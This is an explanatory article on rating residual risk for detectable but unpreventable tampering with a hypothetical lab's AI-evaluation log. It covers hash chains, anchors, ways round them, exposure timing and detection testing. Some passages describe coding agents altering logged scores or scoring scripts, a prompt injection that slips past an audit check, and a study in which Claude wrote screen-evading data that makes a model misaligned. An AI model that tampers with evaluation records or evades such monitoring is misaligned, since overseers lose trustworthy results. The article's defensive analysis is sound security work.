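# Residual-Risk Rating in Security Threat Models: When a Lab Can Accept Tampering It Can Detect but Not Prevent

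## What residual risk means when tampering can be seen but not stopped

Threat modelling means working out how people could abuse a system, or how it could fail, and what its owners should do about it. The resulting threat model lists what could go wrong, the controls (safeguards) against each threat, and the risk that remains. SAFECode's *Tactical Threat Modeling* (2017), a guide from an industry association for software security, says the aim is to find the attacks a system must resist and the defences it needs. SAFECode notes that some methods also rate how likely each threat is and how bad its consequences would be. A team can use those ratings to decide what to fix first.

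Some threat-model entries describe tampering with data, code or records that the team would notice but could not prevent, on a system described as only for research. A lab can sometimes rate this risk as low and accept it, but the rating depends on how soon the team would notice and whether the system is really used only for research. Detection could mean an alarm that sounds within seconds or a broken seal that nobody checks for a year.

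In a hypothetical example, a lab logs the results of its AI evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) on a shared computing cluster. Twenty researchers and several automated coding agents can write to the log. The entries form a hash chain, in which each record carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before. Every night, a job saves a copy of the latest fingerprint, called the anchor, in a store that cluster users cannot write to. The lab verifies the log every 24 hours and takes 8 hours to respond to a failed check. The team first uses results about 7 days after logging them. The lab expects 2 tampering events a year and estimates that it would detect 90% of them.

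### Tampering among the six STRIDE threats

Many teams search for threats with STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six threat types. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the procedure: draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, then go through its elements and ask which of the six could happen at each. Applied to the illustrative log, the checklist might produce this:

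| Threat type | Meaning | On the illustrative log |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A script submits results under a colleague's account |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Someone turns a logged "fail" into a "pass" |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A researcher denies having logged a result |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | Unreleased scores reach another company |
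| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | A runaway job fills the disk and logging stops |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A coding agent obtains administrator rights |

Microsoft's definitions of tampering differ slightly. One of its teaching charts has "modifying data or code", which usefully includes the code that computes a score as well as the score. The documentation for its threat modelling tool covers both stored data and data in transit, but describes the modification as malicious. That is too narrow for a lab with coding agents. An agent that rewrites fifty old log entries so that its script will run has no malice, but the log is just as wrong afterwards. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency, is broader. It counts human error among the sources of threats, and points out that an attacker,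 a malicious administrator and an honest mistake can all take the same server offline.

Tampering here means unauthorised alteration, deletion or insertion of data, code or records, by a person or by software, whatever the motive. People who have access can still act without authorisation. All twenty researchers have permission to add results to the log, but that permission does not cover false results.

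### Risk before and after controls

NIST defines risk as typically depending on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Inherent risk is the risk without the controls under discussion. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

Practitioners do not use "inherent" consistently. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines inherent risk as the risk in the absence of any management action, but favours "current risk" because almost every organisation has already taken some action. Yet its template for a risk register (an organisation's running list of its risks) applies "inherent" to the estimate made before each new round of responses, when the controls from earlier rounds are already running. An article from EDRM, an organisation that works on legal e-discovery, identifies a similar contradiction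 in FAIR, a popular method for quantifying information risk, and suggests that such confusion may be why people often disregard inherent risk altogether.

The practical answer is to name the baseline. For the illustrative log, the sensible baseline keeps the cluster's ordinary logins and removes the hash chain, the anchor and the daily check, since those are the controls whose value is in question. Comparing the log with a machine open to the whole internet would exaggerate what those controls achieve.

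Definitions of residual risk agree more closely. NIST's *residual risk* glossary page lists three. Two refer to the risk remaining after an organisation has applied its controls, and the third to the risk remaining after it has documented and performed its responses. The *Residual Risk* entry from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, also refers to measures already implemented. Under all of these definitions, an approval step that the lab hopes to build next quarter does not reduce today's residual risk. However, Quinn, Chua and colleagues allow estimates of likelihood and impact to include planned controls, so a risk entry that counts them should at least mark which controls already exist.

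The same report distinguishes actual residual risk from target residual risk, which is the amount an organisation is prepared to accept. The actual risk should not exceed the target. A lab that has not set a target can still rate a risk "acceptable", but it has nothing to compare that risk with.

### What a warning does and does not change

Preventive controls stop an event, detective controls reveal it, and corrective controls undo its effects. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Separating networks so that an intruder cannot move between them is preventive, an alert when a user downloads unapproved software is detective, and an anti-virus product that quarantines a suspicious file is corrective. The paper also includes deterrent controls, such as a login banner warning of prosecution, and compensating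 controls, which make up for a weakness in another control.

The hash chain, the anchor and the daily check together make a detective control. Such a control reduces risk only if the warning reaches someone who acts on it before the damage spreads, which limits the impact, or if the prospect of a warning deters tampering, which lowers the likelihood. The author must therefore show at least one of these effects before using "detectable" to justify a lower residual risk.

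The lab also needs a way to correct any tampering it detects. The anchor holds a fingerprint of the log, which can help show that the log has changed, but nobody can recover the old entries from it. To recover or replace them, the lab would need a separate copy, or the time and computing budget to run the evaluation again.

Hardware engineers have a vocabulary that makes "detectable" more exact. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, divide physical protection into three categories:

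- Tamper evidence leaves traces for somebody to inspect afterwards, as a seal or an irreversible coating does.
- Tamper resistance raises the effort and cost of getting in. Bank safes work this way, and so do circuit boards coated in epoxy.
- Tamper detection uses sensors to watch for an attack while it is happening and triggers a response, typically wiping cryptographic keys or other sensitive data.

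A hash chain by itself is tamper-evident, meaning that a check can find alterations but the chain does not prevent them. The daily check moves the illustrative log some way towards active detection, but the log is still far from a device that wipes its keys the moment a sensor trips. The lab's check runs only once a day, and people then work for 8 hours to respond. The log has almost no tamper resistance against the twenty researchers, who write to it as a normal part of their job.

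Detection is also a matter of degree. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues monitored radio waves inside a desktop computer case while a robot pushed a needle 0.3 mm thick through each of 250 holes in the lid. The system missed none of the insertions when it measured across a 7 GHz band, but it missed 77.2% of them when it used only a 20 MHz slice of that band. The researchers had set the alarm threshold so that the undisturbed case never triggered it, and a more sensitive setting would presumably have missed fewer insertions but caused false alarms. These figures don't carry over to logs, but they show that a hurried author could call tampering "detectable" whether the system catches all of it or misses most of it.

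### What "cannot prevent" usually means

Tampering described as "not preventable" can usually be prevented, but at a cost or inconvenience that the lab won't accept. The illustrative lab could remove everyone's write access and have one service record results directly from the test runs. It could require a second person to approve every entry. It could also use write-once storage, which would stop people from changing entries later but not from logging false ones.

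All of these have drawbacks. Quinn, Chua and colleagues give the example of multi-factor authentication, which reduces one risk but may introduce another, lost productivity, when users struggle with it. In a research group the harm probably goes beyond lost productivity, because people who find the official log tiresome will start keeping results in private spreadsheets, where no checks run.

Spending more money would not remove all of the risk, because anyone who must be able to write to the log can also write false entries. The single recording service would only move the problem to the test code, since whoever controls that code controls what the service records. Microsoft lists "all authenticated users have benign intent" among the security assumptions that a team ought to challenge, and a log with twenty human writers and several automated ones depends heavily on that assumption.

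Prevention can be partial, and Microsoft argues that a partial measure is much better than none if it makes attacks harder or more expensive, limits the damage or gives defenders time to notice. Write-once storage, for example, would prevent entries from being altered later, leaving false entries as the remaining problem. An honest threat-model entry would therefore replace "cannot prevent" with the options the lab considered, what each would have stopped, and why the lab rejected it.

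### Four responses, and one that does not count

An organisation can respond to a risk in four ways. It can reduce (or "mitigate", in the NIST reports) the risk with controls, avoid it by giving up the activity that creates it, share it with someone else, such as an insurer, or accept it and carry on.

For the illustrative log, reducing the risk might mean cutting the number of writers, and avoiding it might mean keeping evaluation results off the shared cluster. Sharing the risk would help little. Quinn, Chua and colleagues note that a loss of customer trust does not transfer with the financial loss, and much the same is true of the trust a lab loses by publishing a wrong result.

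A lab can also combine these responses. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues compare this to driving with both a seat belt and car insurance. If a lab runs the hash chain to reduce the risk and accepts the risk that remains, it needs to justify both steps.

Pricing the alternatives can change how a risk is handled. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance that a natural disaster cuts a company's communications lines, at a cost of $1.5 million, which gives an exposure of $150,000. The owner of the risk first chooses insurance at $150,000 a year. After a manager asks about other options, they find that burying the cables would cost $250,000 once, and they do that instead. An author who writes "cannot prevent" without giving a price has not addressed the manager's question about other options.

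Accepting a risk is a legitimate response, and Quinn, Ivy and colleagues stress that it does not mean calling the risk negligible. Their example is a computer in an unattended reception area, with a 75% chance of theft and a potential loss of $2,000. The owner accepts the risk because the loss is small and has confirmed that the machine holds no confidential or corporate information. A dated memo records the decision, and the risk stays on the register, where people can monitor it.

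Ignoring a risk leaves the machine as exposed as accepting it would, but without the confirmation or the memo. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues don't consider "ignore risk" an available choice, because it amounts to accepting the risk passively. They trace many past security incidents to risk owners who chose to ignore known risks because dealing with them seemed too costly or burdensome. An acceptance is an informed, recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it. If nobody in the illustrative lab makes a decision about the log, the lab will carry the same risk, and no one will know who agreed to it.

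### The one-line entry

A hurried author, filling in the tampering row of the lab's threat model, might write:

> Low: detectable, acceptable for lab

This could turn out to be correct. The trouble is that no reviewer can tell. Quinn, Chua and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as a risk statement that nobody can analyse, and contrast it with one in which a hurricane causes a storm surge, the surge floods a data centre, and the damage to its file servers costs the business revenue. Microsoft expects a well-written threat to name who acts, what they need beforehand, what they do, and what follows for the assets and users affected. The one-line entry has a rating and a verdict, and none of the facts that would support them. A reviewer would have to ask:

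1. What does the check catch? A changed entry and an entry that was false from the start are different problems, and the 90% estimate has to come from somewhere.
2. How long can a false result sit in the log before someone finds it and finishes responding, and does anyone use it in the meantime?
3. Who might tamper, including the coding agents, and would the chance of being caught put them off?
4. Is the lab really low-stakes, or does someone outside the team rely on these results?
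5. Low on what scale? The entry gives no likelihood and no impact, and "Low" could describe the risk with or without the hash chain.
6. Is detection enough for this log, who decided so, and where is the reasoning?
7. What would reopen the decision? NIST describes the validity of any risk assessment as "bounded in time", and the one-line entry has no date.

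## Finding out what the detection control catches

The daily check on the illustrative log compares the log's entries with a fingerprint the lab saved earlier. It can catch only tampering that makes the two disagree, so it misses a good deal of tampering.

### A chain of three records

A hash function turns any input into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two inputs with the same fingerprint. Chronicle's *Security Model*, part of the documentation for a logging package, gives the usual rule for building a chain, which is to join the previous entry's chain fingerprint to the fingerprint of the new entry's content and then hash the result.

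SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. Each new fingerprint is calculated by adding the new score to the previous fingerprint, squaring the sum, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 0, and the log holds three scores: 62, 71 and 58.

- First record: 62² = 3,844, which leaves 853.
- Second record: (853 + 71)² = 853,776, which leaves 344.
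- Third record: (344 + 58)² = 161,604, which leaves 90.

Now someone changes the first score from 62 to 82. The verifier computes 82² = 6,724, which leaves 742, but the log still has 853 beside that record, so the check fails. If the tamperer replaces 853 with 742, the check fails at the second record instead, where the verifier gets 955 but the log has 344.

| Record | Score | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint once the first score is 82 |
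|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62, later 82 | 853 | 742 |
| 2 | 71 | 344 | 955 |
| 3 | 58 | 90 | 256 |

(The toy rule is far too weak for real use. A score of 935 would also give 853.)

### Four ways past the chain

The tamperer can continue past the second record. Writing 742, 955 and 256 into the log makes every link in the chain correct. The rule is public, so a coding agent with write access could recompute the whole log in a few lines of Python. A hash chain stored entirely in a file the tamperer can write to catches little besides accidents and careless people.

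The anchor closes this gap. The lab's separate store holds "record 3: 90", but the rewritten log gives 256 at record 3, so the check fails. The anchor has to include the record's position because the log will have grown by the next check, and its latest fingerprint will have changed even without tampering. The lab also has to keep its old anchors. If each night's job overwrote the previous anchor, a tamperer could rewrite the log and let the job save the forged fingerprint before the next check.

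Cutting off the newest records is easier still. Without its third record, the log is still a valid chain, ending in 344. The usual defense is a signed checkpoint, in which the software records the log's length and current fingerprint and signs them with a secret key. If the checkpoint covers three records and the log has only two, a record is missing. However, Drupal's *Threat model*, written for a module that keeps audit logs on websites, points out that the module's checkpoints are stored in the same database as the log. An attacker who deletes the newest records and every checkpoint that covers them leaves no detectable inconsistency, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

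*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mistake in an earlier research system, KennyLoggings, which stored an unencrypted integrity tag beside each entry. An attacker could delete recent entries, put back the tag from the last surviving one, and pass verification every time. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts its stored tags so that an attacker cannot reuse them.

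Someone might also delete the whole log file. A badly written verification job would then find nothing to read and exit without reporting an error. *Implement Digital Signatures With Hash Chaining*, a control from the open-source finance group FINOS, requires validation to detect missing log files as well as modifications. For the illustrative log, the anchors would prove that a file once existed, but the job still has to treat a missing or empty file as a failure.

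The remaining threat is theft of the signing key, which would let a thief rewrite the log and sign fresh checkpoints for it. Chronicle offers no protection against this. Quipu-Log's *Tamper-evident vs tamper-proof, and the threat model*, a chapter from another logging tool's manual, treats an external anchor as the last line of defence, since the thief cannot make a new history match a fingerprint that somebody else already holds. Drupal recommends timestamps from an outside authority but warns that the thief can get the forged log stamped too. That stamp will be valid and will carry the date it was issued. Only the older stamps contradict the forged log, so they must be kept where the thief cannot erase them.

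Another defence, used by Nitro, is to sign every entry with a new key, then overwrite that key and the secret it came from with their successors. An auditor who kept the starting secret can recompute all the keys, but someone who takes over the machine cannot recover the earlier ones. This protects only entries made before the takeover. The same limit applies to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit trails of AI agents.

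*Agent Flight Recorder* also raises the question of who runs the anchor. Amazon's CloudTrail logs come with integrity digests, but relying on them means trusting Amazon as the operator, so they don't help in a dispute with Amazon. In the illustrative lab, ordinary cluster users cannot write to the anchor store, but some administrator can. If that administrator also runs evaluations, the anchor does little to protect the log from that person.

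### What can change between two anchors

An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the lab saved it. Suppose a researcher logs a "fail" at 9 a.m. At 3 p.m. a coding agent changes it to a "pass" and recomputes the chain, and at midnight the job saves the new anchor. That anchor matches the false entry, so no later check will detect the change.

A same-day change, made before the entry is anchored, is never caught, whereas the next check would catch a change to last week's entry (how much harm happens in the meantime is a separate question). On the illustrative log, an entry can go unprotected for up to 24 hours, or 12 hours on average if entries arrive evenly through the day. Quipu-Log recommends shorter anchor intervals to limit how much an attacker can rewrite before detection. An hourly anchor would cut the unprotected period to an hour at most and should add almost no overhead,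 since each anchor is only a position and a fingerprint.

Logging systems for whole computers try to shrink the gap much further. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks that exploit the short delay between an event and its logging. Some defences make the computer wait until each event has been sent to storage that nobody can rewrite. This requires special hardware and slows the computer down. Nitro instead signs each event immediately and stores it later.

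### Merkle trees and the cost of checking

To verify a hash chain, the lab has to read every entry between one anchor and the next. That's easy for a log of evaluation results but burdensome for one with tens of millions of entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree instead. The bottom row of the tree holds the fingerprint of each entry. Hashing each neighbouring pair together produces one fingerprint in the row above, and this repeats until there is a single fingerprint at the top, called the root, which depends on every entry.

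To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, and an auditor recomputes the path up to the root. With 80 million entries, the path has about 27 steps. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced such proofs in 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. A second type of proof shows that two roots from different dates agree on the entries they share. An operator who rolls back the log and writes a different history cannot produce this second proof.

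The tree makes frequent checks practical and lets an outsider verify a single result without receiving the rest of the log, but it catches no alteration that a fully checked, anchored chain would miss. Somebody still has to do the checking. According to Crosby and Wallach, if the operator knows that nobody will audit a particular entry, the log is not tamper-evident at all.

Measured performance varies widely. On a single processor core, the 2009 prototype logged 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures, and Crosby and Wallach also report more than 8,000 audits per second. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, QuickLog2, the fastest of the earlier tamper-evident systems, added between 15.9% and 895.1% to the processor time of benchmark programs. Under heavy load it also lost between 31% and 98% of the log records, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. These losses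 affect detection too, because a check cannot tell that a record is missing if it was lost before the system signed it.

Those benchmarks record the system calls of a busy machine, though, and an evaluation log grows far more slowly, so performance is unlikely to be a good reason for the illustrative lab to go without a chain. It would be a better reason to avoid a blockchain, which has several networked machines agree on each addition. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists the extra machines and the delay among a blockchain's drawbacks. A single research group can get most of a blockchain's benefit from an anchor in a store that its members don't control.

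### Records that were false from the start

Suppose a researcher logs a score of 82 for a model that scored 62. The chain includes the 82, the anchor covers it, and every later check passes. The same thing happens if a coding agent edits the scoring script, or if someone runs an evaluation five times and logs only the best run. A better hash function would not help, because the entry was already false when it was first logged.

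The developers of logging tools are mostly frank about this, and their claims line up fairly well:

| Tampering | Chronicle | Drupal's module | Quipu-Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a stored entry | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Cutting off the newest entries | Detects truncated exports | Detects, unless the attacker also removes the checkpoints | Detects if a checkpoint exists |
| Rewriting the log with a stolen key | No protection | Needs outside timestamps or write-once copies | Needs an external anchor |
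| Logging something false | Cannot tell | Keeps the false content, but records who acted | Claims that access controls keep forged records out |
| Never logging the event | No claim | Does not detect | No claim |

These are claims about design, not measured detection rates. Quipu-Log's claim about forged records, which concerns attackers with a stolen login token, looks too strong. Access controls can stop a thief whose token lacks write permission, but a thief with a writer's token can write whatever that writer could.

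Drupal's approach to false entries is worth copying. Its module records the account and page that the software itself observes, overriding whatever the caller supplied. If the illustrative lab did the same with accounts and job numbers, a false score would at least be recorded under the right account.

False entries are the main reason the example assumes 90% detection and not 100%. Suppose nine in ten tampering events alter entries that an anchor already covers, and the check catches all of them. The other tenth are false entries and same-day rewrites, and the check catches none of those, so overall detection is 90%. If half of all tampering were false entries, the same chain on the same schedule would catch 50% at best. The detection rate depends on how people and agents tamper as much as on the control, so an author cannot copy it from a tool's documentation.

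### Manipulation that leaves the records consistent

A lab can catch some false entries by checking their content, but these checks have a similar limit. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) works out this limit for AI agents that vet applicants for a consumer credit product. The paper distinguishes three levels of assurance. Prevention means the threat cannot succeed in any case that complies with the system's rules. Detection means the threat may succeed for a while, but a defined check at audit time is certain to expose it. Mitigation reduces the threat without guaranteeing prevention or detection.

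The audit check detects prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions or misleading values in material that an AI reads, only when the injection pushes a decision away from the applicable policy. The vetting system reduces each applicant's documents to a few fields before the model reads them, but a crafted value can survive inside a permitted field. The check compares the factors that drove the decision, as the log records them, with the factors that the policy calls for. It flags the case if they differ, so it misses manipulation that leaves the decision consistent with the policy.

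A crafted value could lift an applicant above the credit score at which the policy waives extra verification. The agent would then waive it, as the policy requires, and the check would find nothing wrong. Guda and colleagues state this as a formal proposition, but the proof does little more than restate how the check works. The proposition is useful in practice because it makes a threat model's author specify which manipulations "detectable" covers.

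Even the guaranteed part holds only if every action by the agents passes through the recording layer and nobody can rewrite the log. Guda and colleagues assume that the log cannot be rewritten, and a chain with an anchor is one way to support that assumption. They also acknowledge that a perfectly reconstructable record can contain a wrong decision. The most consequential failure in their own deployment involved no attacker. The agents kept applying an outdated policy while its replacement waited for approval, and internal auditors noticed this after the system's monitoring had missed it.

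The illustrative lab could build a comparable check by keeping the raw model outputs, rerunning the scoring script every night and comparing the scores with the log. That would catch someone who enters 82 for outputs that score 62. It would miss outputs that came from a different model, or from a model that had trained on the test questions, because in both cases the logged score would still match the outputs. To catch a swapped model, someone would have to repeat the evaluation from the beginning, perhaps for a random sample, but that would still not expose a model that had trained on the questions.

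Training data has the same problem. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model to write data that would pass an automated screen but make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers did not want. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the screen, and the screen resembled one of several defences that Anthropic uses on real training data. Still, a hash chain over that dataset would verify, because nobody altered the data after it was created. A lab therefore cannot use its detection rate for altered files to estimate how often it would notice data that was already harmful when it arrived.

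### Testing the control with planted alterations

The lab can also measure its detection rate. NIST's test plan for a data-integrity system has a format worth borrowing, in which each test case lists the starting conditions, steps, expected results and actual results. One of its requirements covers targeted changes by malicious insiders with elevated privileges. The system must log and report changes to files and backups, and contain the accounts involved. The overall result is usually a pass or a fail, which can show that a system can detect something, but the lab needs repeated trials to estimate the probability of detection.

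For the illustrative log, a test could run as follows:

1. List the kinds of tampering the lab expects, in roughly the expected proportions. Include recomputed chains, missing entries, same-day edits and false scores.
2. Log some dummy evaluations under ordinary names, so that the test does not corrupt results anyone needs. Take a full backup.
3. Have someone who does not run the checks make the alterations at random times and keep a private list. They should work on the live log, because a copy would test the verification code but not the nightly job or the alerts.
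4. Leave the normal schedule alone, and don't warn the people who respond.
5. Count an alteration as found only if a report reaches someone who can act on it.
6. Restore the log, and note any alarms that the planted alterations do not explain.

The fifth step is stricter than it may look. Drupal's module writes its critical alert when the stored verdict on a log changes from good to broken. Someone with access to the database can prevent the alert by setting the verdict to "broken" before tampering. The status page still shows the broken chain, but someone has to open the page to see it.

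Suppose the lab plants 20 alterations and finds 18. The observed rate is 90%, but with so few trials luck plays a large part. If the true rate were 80%, the lab would still find 18 or more about one time in five. A standard way to express this uncertainty is an exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the detection rate *p* at which finding 18 or more out of 20 would have a probability of only 2.5%:

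190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰ = 0.025

The lower end of the interval is about 68%. The upper end is about 99%, the detection rate at which the probability of finding 18 or fewer out of 20 would be 2.5%. With 2 tampering events a year, the lab might miss one every 19 months at the lower end or one every 40 years at the upper end. Finding 180 out of 200 would narrow the interval to roughly 85% to 94%. Even finding 20 out of 20 would leave the lower end at 83%.

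The calculation assumes that the planted alterations are independent and resemble the tampering the lab will face. Hash checks fit this assumption badly because, as long as the job runs and the alert arrives, they catch a given type of edit every time or never. Suppose the 18 successes were all changes to anchored entries, and the two misses were a same-day rewrite and a false score. The lab could plant another 180 changes to anchored entries, find them all, and report 99% detection without improving the control. It should report 18 out of 18 for anchored entries and 0 out of 2 for the other edits alongside the total, and use the 68% to 99% range only if the planted mix is a fair guess at the mix of real tampering.

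## Measuring how long tampering can do harm

A lab that detects 90% of tampering gains little if it always finds out after people have acted on the false data. The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed measuring this problem with time-based security, a method that expresses every part of a defence as an amount of time.

### Protection, detection and reaction

Protection time, P, is how long a safeguard holds an attacker up. Detection time, D, is how long the defender takes to notice the attack, and reaction time, R, is how long the defender then takes to stop it and repair the damage. A system is secure if

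P > D + R

A bank vault fits this formula well, because people already describe a vault by how long a cutting torch needs to get through it. Schwartau's other example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. A hammer breaks the glass at once, so P is zero. The sensors react within a second, and the robbers assume they have two minutes before the police arrive. With no protection time, the formula cannot hold, and the quantity to measure is the exposure time:

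E = D + R

For the shop, E is 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much jewellery someone can carry off in that time.

Schwartau recommends setting P to zero for computer networks because nobody knows how long their defences would last. That seems too pessimistic for a well-run network facing outsiders, but zero is accurate for the example log, since the twenty researchers and the coding agents already have write access and need no time to break in.

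Reaction consists of notifying someone, getting that person to where they can act, and fixing the problem. In Schwartau's hypothetical network, the alarm goes off within 10 seconds, notification takes 2 minutes, travel takes 5 minutes and repair takes 2 minutes. The exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and a better alarm could remove only the 10 seconds.

### The first-use test

Robbers do harm as soon as they reach the jewellery, but a false log entry does none until a person or program relies on it. Schwartau accepts that the method must treat different kinds of breach separately. For tampering, the main change is to compare the exposure time with the time of first use.

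Suppose someone alters an entry *t* hours after a researcher logged it, and the team first uses the entry *U* hours after logging. The lab finishes responding at *t* + D + R. Nobody relies on the false entry if

*t* + D + R < *U*

If the tampering happens soon after logging, *t* is close to zero and the condition becomes *D* + *R* < *U*. A lab can therefore rely on detection without prevention if the exposure ends before the data is first used. Otherwise, the lab must be able to reverse any harm the false data causes before the exposure ends.

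For the illustrative log, the worst case is a change made just after a check. It goes undetected for 24 hours until the next check, and the lab then takes 8 hours to respond, so the exposure time is 32 hours. First use comes at 168 hours, which leaves a margin of 136 hours. On average, a change waits half the interval between checks, so the average exposure time is 12 + 8 = 20 hours.

Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, reach the same formula for the average by modelling a contest between an attacker who strikes at regular intervals and a defender who checks at regular intervals. In their model, the attacker controls the system for half the checking interval, plus the detection time, plus the reaction time. (Detection time there means the time a check needs to reach a verdict, which is close to zero for a short log.)

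The formula does not depend on protection time as long as the defender checks often enough relative to how often attacks come. Slowing an attack delays its success, but it still succeeds at a random point between two checks, and the attacker then keeps control for just as long. With daily checks and 2 tampering events a year, the illustrative lab easily meets this condition, so it would gain more from faster checks and a faster response than from slowing attacks down. The model leaves out attacks the defender never detects, so the 20 hours apply only to the 90% of tampering the lab expects to find.

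The result of the test depends heavily on who uses the log and when people are at work:

| Illustrative case | Longest wait for a check | Reaction | Longest exposure | First use | Exposure ends in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 24 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours | 168 hours | Yes |
| Alert waits over a weekend | 24 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 168 hours | Yes |
| Alert waits through a ten-day closure | 24 hours | 248 hours | 272 hours | 168 hours | No |
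| Program reads the log every hour | 24 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours | 1 hour | No |
| Same program, with hourly checks | 1 hour | 8 hours | 9 hours | 1 hour | No |

The weekend case uses Schwartau's figure of up to 64 hours for notification, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. The lab still passes, but with 72 hours to spare instead of 136. It fails in the case of the ten-day closure, though perhaps nobody uses the results while everyone is away, but a program that reads the log keeps running through the holidays.

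### Late changes and automated readers

The "yes" rows in the table assume tampering happens soon after logging. If someone changes an entry on the sixth day, the lab has only a day to find and fix the change. If tampering is equally likely at any time between an entry's first anchor and its first use, an interval that averages 156 hours, about one detectable change in eight (20 ÷ 156) would still be uncorrected when the team uses the result.

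The team can easily close this gap by rerunning the verification immediately before it uses the results and putting off the decision if the check fails.

The hourly program is a harder problem. Suppose it reads the latest scores and gives more computing time to the models that did best. If a coding agent changes a 62 to an 82, the program acts on the false score within an hour, and may have read it 32 times by the time the lab finishes responding. Hourly checks would reduce this to 9 times, but even with instant detection, people would still take 8 hours to respond.

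The lab could have the program verify the log each time before reading it and stop if the check fails. But new entries have no anchor until that night, so the program would have to ignore them until then, or the lab would have to anchor each entry as it arrives. Neither change would catch a score that was false when someone logged it.

The alternative is to make the program's actions reversible. If the program only allocates computing time, a false score wastes some of that time and the lab can start again. If it also deletes the models with the lowest scores to free up disk space, a false score could cause it to delete a model that the lab cannot easily recreate.

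### What breach statistics can and cannot supply

A lab that has never timed its own detection and response may want to borrow figures from elsewhere. The available statistics mostly describe break-ins.

Farhang and Grossklags took their data from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection that then held 5,856 reports of data breaches up to 2016. They kept the 1,795 incidents that involved malware or hacking. Only 325 of these had a usable discovery time, and 150 had an exact one. Across those 150, victims took 198 days on average to discover the breach. They discovered 23% within 20 days and 33% within 60. The shortest time was 10 hours and the longest was 6 years, although Farhang and Grossklags suspect the start date for the 6-year case is wrong.

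The 198-day average is probably too high even for its own period, because the calculation excluded many of the fastest discoveries. It left out incidents whose reports gave only a unit, such as "minutes", with no number. A separate table in the paper lists 34 incidents with known containment times, and in 14 of them the victim discovered the breach in "seconds" or "minutes", so none of those 14 could count towards the average.

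Data on reaction times are worse. The database measures containment time from the first compromise, so it should always be longer than discovery time, but in many entries it is shorter. Farhang and Grossklags conclude that many reporters probably entered recovery time instead. The 58 usable values average about 10 days, but Farhang and Grossklags found the timing data insufficient for robust conclusions.

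Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives more recent figures from Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business. In its 2025 investigations, the median time that intruders went undetected was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%. Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median largely to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, where standard monitoring tools usually don't run. The difference between the earlier average of 198 days and this median of 14 does not measure progress, because a few very long cases can pull up an average but barely move a median, and the two sets of victims are different.

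The illustrative lab should keep 24 hours in its calculation rather than use any of these numbers, because a daily check finds a changed entry at the next run, however well the tamperer hides. The statistics are more useful for tampering that the check cannot catch, such as false scores, which the lab would discover by luck or suspicion, as many companies discover intruders.

The closest match in Kutscher's data may be the cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and so have legitimate access. These cases went undetected for a median of 122 days, the same as espionage. If false scores on the illustrative log took that long to find, nine-tenths of tampering events would last 20 hours each and one-tenth would last 122 days. Average exposure across all tampering would then be about 13 days, almost all of it from the tenth that the check misses. An author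 who reports an average exposure of 20 hours should therefore state that the figure covers only detected tampering, and assume that the rest lasts beyond first use.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

An alert shortens exposure only if someone responds to it, and false alarms make that less likely. Suppose the illustrative lab's check also fails once a month for harmless reasons, such as a storage outage. The lab would get 12 false alarms a year and 1.8 real ones, so about seven in eight would be false. A researcher who has dismissed several in a row will probably dismiss the next one too.

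If the alarm repeats every night, each ignored alarm adds 24 hours to the exposure time. The lab could ignore five alarms, act on the sixth, and still finish within 152 hours. Ignoring one more would extend the exposure to 176 hours, past first use. If the alarm sounds only when the log's status first changes, as in Drupal's module, the lab could miss the tampering altogether by ignoring a single alarm.

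The lab can reduce false alarms by separating their causes. "Could not reach the anchor store" and "fingerprint does not match" should be different messages that go to different people. Researchers should correct honest mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one unchanged, so that a mismatch always means something is wrong.

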